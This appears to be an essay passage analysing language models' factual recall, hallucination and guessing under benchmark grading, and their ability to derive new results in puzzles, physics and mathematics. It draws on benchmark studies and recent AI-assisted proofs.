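*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests storage and retrieval separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in its original context. The researchers give the model the article's text up to the answer, typically about 100 words, and ask it to continue. In a second version, they replace the last sentence with a question. They chose facts that should be hard to guess from the preceding text. The model answers eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right in either version. It has to answer without first writing a chain of thought, which might let it work out the answer from other facts.

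To count as knowing the fact, the model must pass four ordinary questions without the article's text. Two are direct questions, which follow the order of the article, such as where Oasis first played. The other two reverse the order and ask which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk. The researchers ask these questions both with and without thinking, which gives five possible results:

| Result | Encoded? | Known? |
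|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | Not even with thinking |
| Encoding failure | No | Not even with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% of them without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models stored far more facts but were no better at retrieving the ones they had stored. Encoding failures fell from 85% in the 1-billion-weight model to 23% in the 27-billion-weight model, while recall failures became more common, peaking at 40% without thinking.

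Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. If it had a 92% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would pass all four only 72% of the time. But the definitions cannot explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its encoded facts even on direct questions.

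The researchers used page views to compare facts from popular and rarely visited articles. For Gemini 3 Pro, the most popular fifth and the least popular fifth of pages gave these results:

| | Popular pages | Rarely visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

So models make more errors on rare facts, as the weak claim predicts, but mostly because they cannot retrieve those facts. Rare facts probably appear in fewer wordings, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that small models had more trouble retrieving invented facts that appeared in fewer wordings. Nobody has tested whether this explains the retrieval failures in the commercial models.

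Questions that reversed the order of the article were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 74% of encoded facts on these questions, about 9 percentage points less than on direct ones, and thinking reduced the difference to 2 points. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The researchers conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions but cannot always retrieve it. But a model that sees "Oasis" among the options could also pick it by using the forward link from Oasis to the Boardwalk, without having stored the reverse link.

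The high encoding rates may not apply to facts outside Wikipedia, because developers are likely to include Wikipedia in training and it covers relatively prominent facts. Learning theory predicts the most hallucinations on facts that appear only once in the training data, and a private person's birthday is more likely to appear only once than the site of a famous band's first concert.

### Does thinking derive a fact or retrieve it?

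In models built to think by default, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of those it had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model find a stored answer, but the evidence is not conclusive, because a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examined how thinking helps models recall facts, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, one of its test sets, require only a single fact. Thinking still helped, and in some cases nearly doubled the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once in many attempts. Questions that needed several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones, though there were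 too few for a precise comparison.

Thinking helps partly because writing a longer text gives the model more computation, whatever the text says. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so part of the benefit came from the added length. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

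Real chains of thought also contain useful facts. The researchers had a language model list the facts in each chain and remove any statement that gave away the answer. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking switched off. These facts restored most of the benefit of thinking over repeated attempts and helped more than meaningless text of a similar length.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking switched off, it answered "Jitari Malla", which is wrong. With thinking switched on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. When the researchers gave it the facts from this list, but not the statement naming the tenth king, it still answered correctly with thinking switched off. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king.

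This is like reciting the alphabet to remember which letter follows Q. Listing the first nine kings helps the model retrieve the name of the tenth, but the model does not derive that name from the list, because the first nine names do not imply it. For arbitrary facts, thinking therefore seems to be a way of searching memory, and its benefits here are not evidence that models derive facts from causes.

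Gekhman and colleagues think related facts account for most of the benefit, but extra computation may matter more when the model gets only one attempt. With ordinary thinking, the model scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, only slightly higher than with filler.

Developers can also train a model to retrieve facts better. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy on new questions from the same collection rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches not used in this training, it rose from 30.7% to 34.9%. The gain on the harder SimpleQA was too small to be statistically reliable. The chains of thought grew slightly longer, from an average of 94 tokens to 107,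 but the reasoning did not look consistently better, and often the model simply reached the correct answer sooner.

Thinking can also introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each chain of thought and compared chains that contained a false one with chains that did not:

| Test | Correct answers when all checked facts were true | Correct answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
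| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions may produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with false facts were still less likely to be correct. In a simulation, keeping only reasoning chains with verified facts raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The gains were modest because a model can list true facts about a subject and still fail to retrieve the one it needs.

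### Guessing and not knowing

A model that cannot retrieve a fact can still avoid a false statement by abstaining. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that measures this. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, where they work, released a harder version in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

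incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10, its hallucination rate is 50%, although only 10% of its responses are false. This is one reason published rates can differ enormously. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's own test gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company revised to 2% on launch day. Artificial Analysis put the same model's rate at about 50%.

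The firm also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and from the current rankings. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones. The range for GPT-6.2 Astra is based on its place in the rankings, where only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate.

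| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 65–79% | about 12–21% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

Gemini 4 Argon gave the fewest correct answers but also the fewest wrong ones. When the models did not have the answer, Gemini 4 Argon usually declined, while GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

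Comparing versions of a model also shows that how much it guesses can change without a change in how much it knows. The hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, while accuracy as measured by Artificial Analysis went from 56% to 55%. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate also varied with the amount of thinking for Gemini 4 Carbon, from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort.

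Very small models can have low rates too. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded on the older version of the test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights. A model that small cannot have stored much, but it can still keep its rate low by abstaining.

The hallucination rate measures guessing imperfectly. A correct guess raises a model's accuracy and is not counted in the rate. The rate also counts a wild guess the same as a well-founded answer that turns out to be wrong. Even a model that answered only when it had a 90% chance of being right would give some false answers. A more accurate model has only the harder questions left to get wrong, so comparisons between models with very different accuracy are rough.

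Even so, the spread in hallucination rates is hard to reconcile with the strong claim. The developers do not publish full details of their training, but all five models are large language models that learned mainly by predicting text and then went through post-training. If interpolation itself made a model state falsehoods whenever it lacked a fact, all five rates should be high, but they range from 4% to 59%. The difference may lie partly in post-training, which can train a model to abstain when its internal signals indicate that a name is unfamiliar.

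Whether a source that fails to answer half the questions is reliable depends on what the user needs. Someone checking a drug dose may prefer no answer to a wrong one, while someone trying to remember a film title may prefer a guess. Causal reasoning would not supply the missing facts, though a defender of the strong claim could still call such a source unreliable.

Models have also improved quickly by this measure. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. A year later, on a harder set of questions, every model in the table gave at least three times as many correct answers as false ones.

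### How grading rewards guessing

Some of the best models still guess often, which is puzzling if post-training can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even guessing a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

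Suppose two models can each recall the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. Binary grading gives the first model 60 points and the second 64, so a developer who picks the higher score will choose the model that guesses, even though it made 36 false statements and the other made none.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and subtracting points for wrong answers. The penalty has to make answering worthwhile above the threshold and costly below it. If the model has a probability p of being right and the penalty is c, its expected score for answering is

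p − (1 − p)c

Abstaining scores 0. For the two to be equal when p = t, we need t = (1 − t)c, so

c = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is therefore 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues give 2 for the 75% threshold, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) With a penalty of 3, the model that abstains still scores 60, while the one that guesses scores 64 − 3 × 36 = −44.

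Artificial Analysis's net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so it corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Applying the other penalties to the same results changes the ranking:

| Model | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | about 43 | about −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 45 | about 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | about 13 | about −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | about 42 | about 30 |

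Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead when a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains. With a penalty of 3, it is roughly level with the two Gemini models, and with a penalty of 9, Gemini 4 Argon scores highest of the four. The models might score differently if they were tested under the harsher rules, because a model that knew about the penalty might abstain more often. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold, so that a good model could adjust to it and testers could check whether it does.

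They also argue that separate hallucination tests will achieve little while the main benchmarks reward guessing. Some rankings have begun to take hallucination into account. AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main index, and the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's high index score to its lower hallucination rate. The firm's benchmark for legal work gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. These changes give developers a reason to train models to abstain, but they do not show that grading caused the earlier guessing.

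### Search and supplied documents

A model with access to a search engine or a document can look up a fact it has not stored. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they do not consider it a complete solution. When a search finds nothing useful, binary grading still rewards a guess. Search also does little to prevent mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word.

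The best models can now find a passage in a long text with few errors. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model must find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long text. The software developer Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of up to a million.

Combining information from many passages is harder. The data company Surge AI built a benchmark called GDP.pdf from 100 professional documents totaling 4,592 pages, including tables, charts and footnotes. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. In September 2026 results from Artificial Analysis (2026), the three highest scorers were GPT-6 Astra with 33.2% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2%.

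The scores are low partly because an answer must meet every criterion to pass, and each document has about 13. A model that met each of 13 criteria 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them only about a third of the time. An answer can also fail by leaving something out, which is not a hallucination. Still, most answers contained a mistake or an omission even though the model had the documents, which matters to anyone who relies on the whole answer.

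### Can a model check what it writes?

Marcus blamed the false biography of Harry Shearer partly on the model's inability to check its output against a source such as Wikipedia. This is a fair description of a model that answers in one pass from its weights, but not of language models in general. Gekhman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash web search and had it label the facts in its own earlier chains of thought as true or false, one at a time, with the option to abstain if it could not tell. People who reviewed a small sample of its verdicts, excluding abstentions, judged almost 100% of them correct.

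So the same model that had produced false statements could identify them when it had a search engine and a separate request for each one. The sample was small, and the claims it abstained on probably included vague ones, which are harder to check. But a chatbot won't necessarily run such a check before it answers. Shearer's false biography apparently came from a product that searches the web. A long biography may contain dozens of factual claims, and checking them as Gekhman and colleagues did would take a separate search-enabled request for each.

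## How well deployed models work out new answers

A model has to derive the answer to a new puzzle or the proof of an open conjecture, because a search engine can only supply what somebody has recorded. The strong claim implies that models will fail at such tasks unless a blend of old answers happens to fit, and several tests from 2023 and 2024 seemed to support that prediction.

### Altered puzzles

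A model that has memorised the answer to a well-known puzzle should get it wrong when a detail changes, as ChatGPT did with steel and feathers. Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* gives another example, the Alice in Wonderland riddle. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. Chollet reports that language models usually got this right for numbers common in online versions, such as three brothers and two sisters, but soon made mistakes with other numbers.

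Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested the same weakness on school arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned problems from a popular benchmark into templates and varied the names and numbers. Accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and adding an irrelevant remark lowered it by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

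In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. One change was to do addition in base 9, where "10" means nine. There, 27 + 15 is 43, because 7 + 5 is one nine plus 3, which leaves 3 and carries 1. GPT-4 did much worse on the altered tasks than on the originals, though it still got some right. Its scores fell between what we would expect from pure recall and what we would expect from a fully general procedure.

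The more recent *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The questions come in families of four that need the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a changed puzzle or accepted a false premise. Only about 9% of all responses were wrong, so fewer than one response in 100 contained one of these mistakes. Many of the questions had no familiar version, so this figure is not the error rate for altered puzzles.

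The exam includes 40 families on mathematics and on manipulating symbols by rule, which are closer to the older tests. For an average family of this type, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 98.3% chance of answering all four versions correctly four times each, compared with 30% for the much smaller GPT-6 Luna. Chollet lists sensitivity to wording among the problems inherent in curve fitting that larger models will not fix. The exam results suggest that the problem is real but that its severity depends heavily on the model.

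### Inferring causes from correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test that a model should fail if it only repeats causal claims from its training text. Each question lists the correlations among two to six variables and proposes a causal link, and the model must say whether the link follows. The variables are named only by letters, so knowledge of real-world causes doesn't help.

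Suppose a closed system has three variables, A, B and C. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. If C caused either of the others, or passed an influence from one to the other, A and B would be correlated. So A and B must each cause C, as rain and a sprinkler each make a lawn wet. Suppose instead that A and B are correlated but become independent once C is held fixed. Three structures fit: A could cause C, which causes B; B could cause C, which causes A; or C could cause both. So it does not follow that A causes C.

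You can answer every question of this kind with a short procedure: link all the variables, remove the link between any two that are independent, and then use patterns like the one with the lawn to find the direction of the remaining links. This assumes, as the questions state, that there are no hidden variables.

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models, which performed close to chance. Fine-tuning on more than 200,000 examples helped, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned models interpolated, since the procedure gives the same answer whatever the variables are called. Zhao and colleagues later found something similar with letter tasks. But all 17 models predate reasoning models, and the procedure, which removes links one by one, is hard to carry out without writing down the steps.

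### ARC-AGI and test-time adaptation

Chollet designed ARC-AGI in 2018 and 2019 to measure how well a system handles tasks it could not have practised. Each puzzle shows three or four pairs of grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires knowledge of language or facts about the world.

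According to *Deep Learning with Python*, developers scaled up their base models roughly 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but scores on the original ARC-AGI rose only from 0% to about 10%. Chollet thinks his readers would easily score above 95%. In December 2024, however, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000 per puzzle.

Chollet explains the jump as test-time adaptation. He argues that a base model acquires useful abstractions in training but cannot recombine them when it meets a new problem, while a system that adapts can. The system can adapt by adjusting some of the model's weights using the puzzle's examples, or by searching for a rule that fits them. For example, if the rule is to mirror the grid and then swap two colours, the system might first try mirroring alone and find that this does not reproduce the examples. It might then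 try mirroring followed by a swap, find that this works for all of them, and apply it to the new grid.

This explanation keeps the claim about base models but narrows it. Adjusting the weights on a puzzle's examples is still curve fitting by gradient descent. Most reasoning models are transformers whose weights stay fixed while they work, so the same fitted curve determines every step of the search. If such a system can handle new problems, fitting a curve does not prevent derivation, although evaluating the curve once may not be enough. This agrees with theoretical results showing that chain of thought greatly increases what a transformer can compute.

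Chollet also objects to the cost. In principle, a computer could solve ARC-AGI by listing every possible program and testing each one on the examples, which would not require much intelligence. The o3 results partly fit this picture, since spending 100 times as much raised the score by only 12 percentage points. He adds that o3 failed many puzzles that people find easy, and his group later built a second, harder version of the test. But an objection about cost is different from the strong claim, which implies that no amount of computing would let such a model derive anything new.

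### Unpublished physics calculations

Puzzles test whether a model can follow an unfamiliar rule, but critics are more interested in new knowledge. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models left most of its research-level physics problems unsolved. Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models with tools such as code execution, on 50 unpublished research problems. Experts supplied the problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day.

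Every answer is a number or a short list of numbers that would be hard to guess. The agents tried each problem once with web search and once without:

| Model | Solved with search | Solved without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With search, GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem on average. The only problem it missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved that problem either.

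Chandra and colleagues cannot rule out that some answers had leaked, because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems. But leaked answers are unlikely to explain the best result. The researchers at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors and that the model was right. A model that had memorised those solutions would have repeated the errors.

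Memory still played a large part. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from research papers, which the agents usually did not receive. Since blocking web search made little difference, the researchers conclude that the models had memorised much of the literature. The models combined recall and derivation by retrieving published formulas and using them to calculate numbers that nobody has published.

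Some of the mistakes look like interpolation, because the agent followed the nearest familiar example, as ChatGPT did with steel and feathers. One problem was to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions. Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. In another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting values instead of the ones specified in the question. It did not make this mistake without web access.

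*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could derive 63 published physics results and work out 43 consequences of changed theoretical conditions. They scored 49% to 68% on the published results and, without tools, 19% to 74% on the altered problems. If models could only reproduce derivations from their training data, all of them should do badly on the altered problems. The weakest model did, but the best score on the altered problems was higher than the best score on the published results. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the spread between models is more informative than the comparison between sets.

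### Open problems in mathematics

A language model can't memorise the solution to an open problem, because no text contains it. The training text even favoured the wrong answer for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, and many results in computer science depended on the hypothesis that no method could lower the exponent. A similar hypothesis held that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n³ steps.

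*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both hypotheses, with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, n² is less than 2% larger than n^1.9992. But the hypotheses ruled out any reduction in the exponent.

An internal Anthropic model, Claude, discovered the algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked it to check and improve cryptographic schemes that rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, writing 16 million tokens without human input. The two computer scientists then simplified, strengthened and extended the result. Another paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), followed the same month.

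The algorithm works on a table of N² numbers, each of which is a sum of D products. Earlier researchers had shown that 3SUM and the shortest-route problem can both be turned into the task of finding a selection of these numbers, about N²/√D of them. There were two obvious methods:

- Working out the selected numbers one at a time takes about N²√D operations.
- Filling in the whole table with a fast method published by Don Coppersmith in 1982 takes about N².

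Claude's algorithm starts Coppersmith's method but skips the operations that only contribute to unwanted numbers. For suitable tables this takes N²/D^0.063 operations, fewer than there are numbers in the table. The algorithm works because of special properties of an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

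In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains, mathematicians have two ways to call spaces equivalent. Two spaces are topologically equivalent if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches their points one to one. They are smoothly equivalent if there is such a map that is smooth and has a smooth inverse, which is a stricter condition. For example, y = x³ is a smooth map from the number line to itself, but its inverse, the cube root, is not smooth at zero because its slope is vertical there.

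The conjecture was that any space topologically equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. To refute it, the model had to construct a space that is topologically equivalent to the sphere and prove that it is not smoothly equivalent. It could not check every possible map between the two, because there are infinitely many. It used an invariant, a quantity that is the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces, so two spaces with different values cannot be smoothly equivalent.

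### Recombining known steps

A critic can accept that these answers are new but argue that the models only recombined steps from their training data, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. Schönhage's identity and Coppersmith's method were more than 40 years old, and other researchers had already shown how to turn 3SUM into a problem about tables. Chandra and colleagues call their physics problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend a known result. OpenAI's model gave two proofs about four-dimensional spheres. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) recognised that one of them followed a research programme Morrison had helped to develop and used a tool Morrison and two colleagues had defined.

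But a model can know the possible steps without knowing which ones to take. If a proof has ten steps and each could be any of 100 known moves, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and nearly all of them don't prove the result. In the theoretical example of multiplying 7 by 26, someone had already chosen the steps, and a critic could say that this choice was the real derivation, but no person chose the steps in the 3SUM session.

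The reply also conflicts with Chollet's own account of intelligence. In *Deep Learning with Python* he argues that nothing is entirely without precedent, and that people understand a new situation by recombining abstractions from earlier ones. He says base models lack this ability. So if a model finds a new proof by recombining known ideas, it is doing what he thought a fitted curve could not.

A narrower objection is that the models have not shown they can invent new concepts or choose worthwhile questions. Chandra and colleagues point out that before physicists calculate anything, they construct theories, decide what to ask of them, and turn the questions into calculations. The team found that agents asked to suggest new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and are not good at switching to a simpler problem when the original is too hard. Chandra and colleagues accept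 that this is their experience rather than a measurement, and that other researchers' experiences may differ. Collins raises a similar objection by distinguishing discovery within a closed space from science.

### What a proof checker adds

A model that can find new proofs can also write convincing false ones. Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, removes this problem for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out the definitions, the theorem and every step, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. Anthropic used a model to write a Lean proof of the main results on 3SUM and shortest routes, and of every earlier result they depend on. OpenAI has a Lean proof that an exotic four-dimensional sphere exists.

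Suppose that only one in 1,000 of a model's attempted proofs is correct, and that a checker rejects all the faulty ones. After 5,000 independent attempts, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one proof has passed. The checker doesn't make the model more accurate, but the model and checker together never state a false theorem. When they find no proof, they abstain, like Kalai and colleagues' system with a database and a calculator.

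The checker has to be extremely reliable for this to work. If one attempt in 1,000 were correct and the checker wrongly accepted 1% of the faulty ones, it would pass about ten faulty proofs along with the correct one, so only about 9% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. It is easy to prove that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers. A formal version of a famous conjecture could contain a similar mistake that made it trivial. Go Check Yourself therefore begins *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) by asking whether the Lean statement matches the standard conjecture without hidden assumptions. The checker also verifies only the formal theorem. GeekRadar notes that OpenAI also argues in its papers that there are infinitely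 many exotic spheres, which the Lean theorem does not cover. Morrison has started a project to formalize the other route to the result in Lean.

Most empirical facts can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. No axioms imply a person's birthday, so a program can only compare a proposed date with a record, and the record may be missing or wrong. A search engine helps when a good source exists. Even in theoretical physics, where answers are calculated, Chandra and colleagues had to compare the agents' results with experts' solutions, some of which were wrong. A correct calculation can also fail to describe nature if the theory behind it is false, which only an experiment can reveal.

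### Consistency on easy questions

The models that solve research problems still make mistakes on questions that most people can answer. To measure how consistently models answer such questions correctly, Kelly and colleagues collected six responses to each question. They used these to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in all.

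This is a demanding standard. Suppose a model answers three questions in a family perfectly and gets the fourth right in five of its six attempts. Its accuracy is 23 out of 24, or about 96%. The chance that four attempts picked at random from those six are all correct is

5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/3

so its score for the family is only 33%. These are some of the results for all 136 families:

| Model | Correct on a single attempt | Correct on all 16 attempts |
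|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single attempt, but on average they got 86% of questions right on all 16 attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly and independently over the questions, it would have got about 70% of them right on all 16 attempts. Its actual score was higher because nearly all its errors were repeated failures on a few questions.

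Some of the results suggest that the models usually have the necessary ability but don't always apply it. When a leading model made a mistake in a family, it usually got only one of the four questions wrong. Small models sometimes derived the correct answer and then gave a different one. However, different models tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong. That question may be harder to picture correctly, or the models may share a gap in their training data.

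About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting overlapping keys on a ring. These errors are weak evidence about whether a model can derive an answer, because a correct derivation from a misread picture still gives the wrong result. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its chance of getting all 16 attempts right rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. We would expect this if written steps help a model compute an answer but do little to improve its initial reading of an image.

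People make mistakes on these questions too. Kelly and colleagues gave one question from each family to four people, who worked without calculators or other tools. The four were right 91% of the time, and all of them were right on 63% of the questions. The comparison with models is rough because the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of the four people solved, and had kept only questions that some model had failed. But it does show that people who can reason still occasionally fail easy questions.
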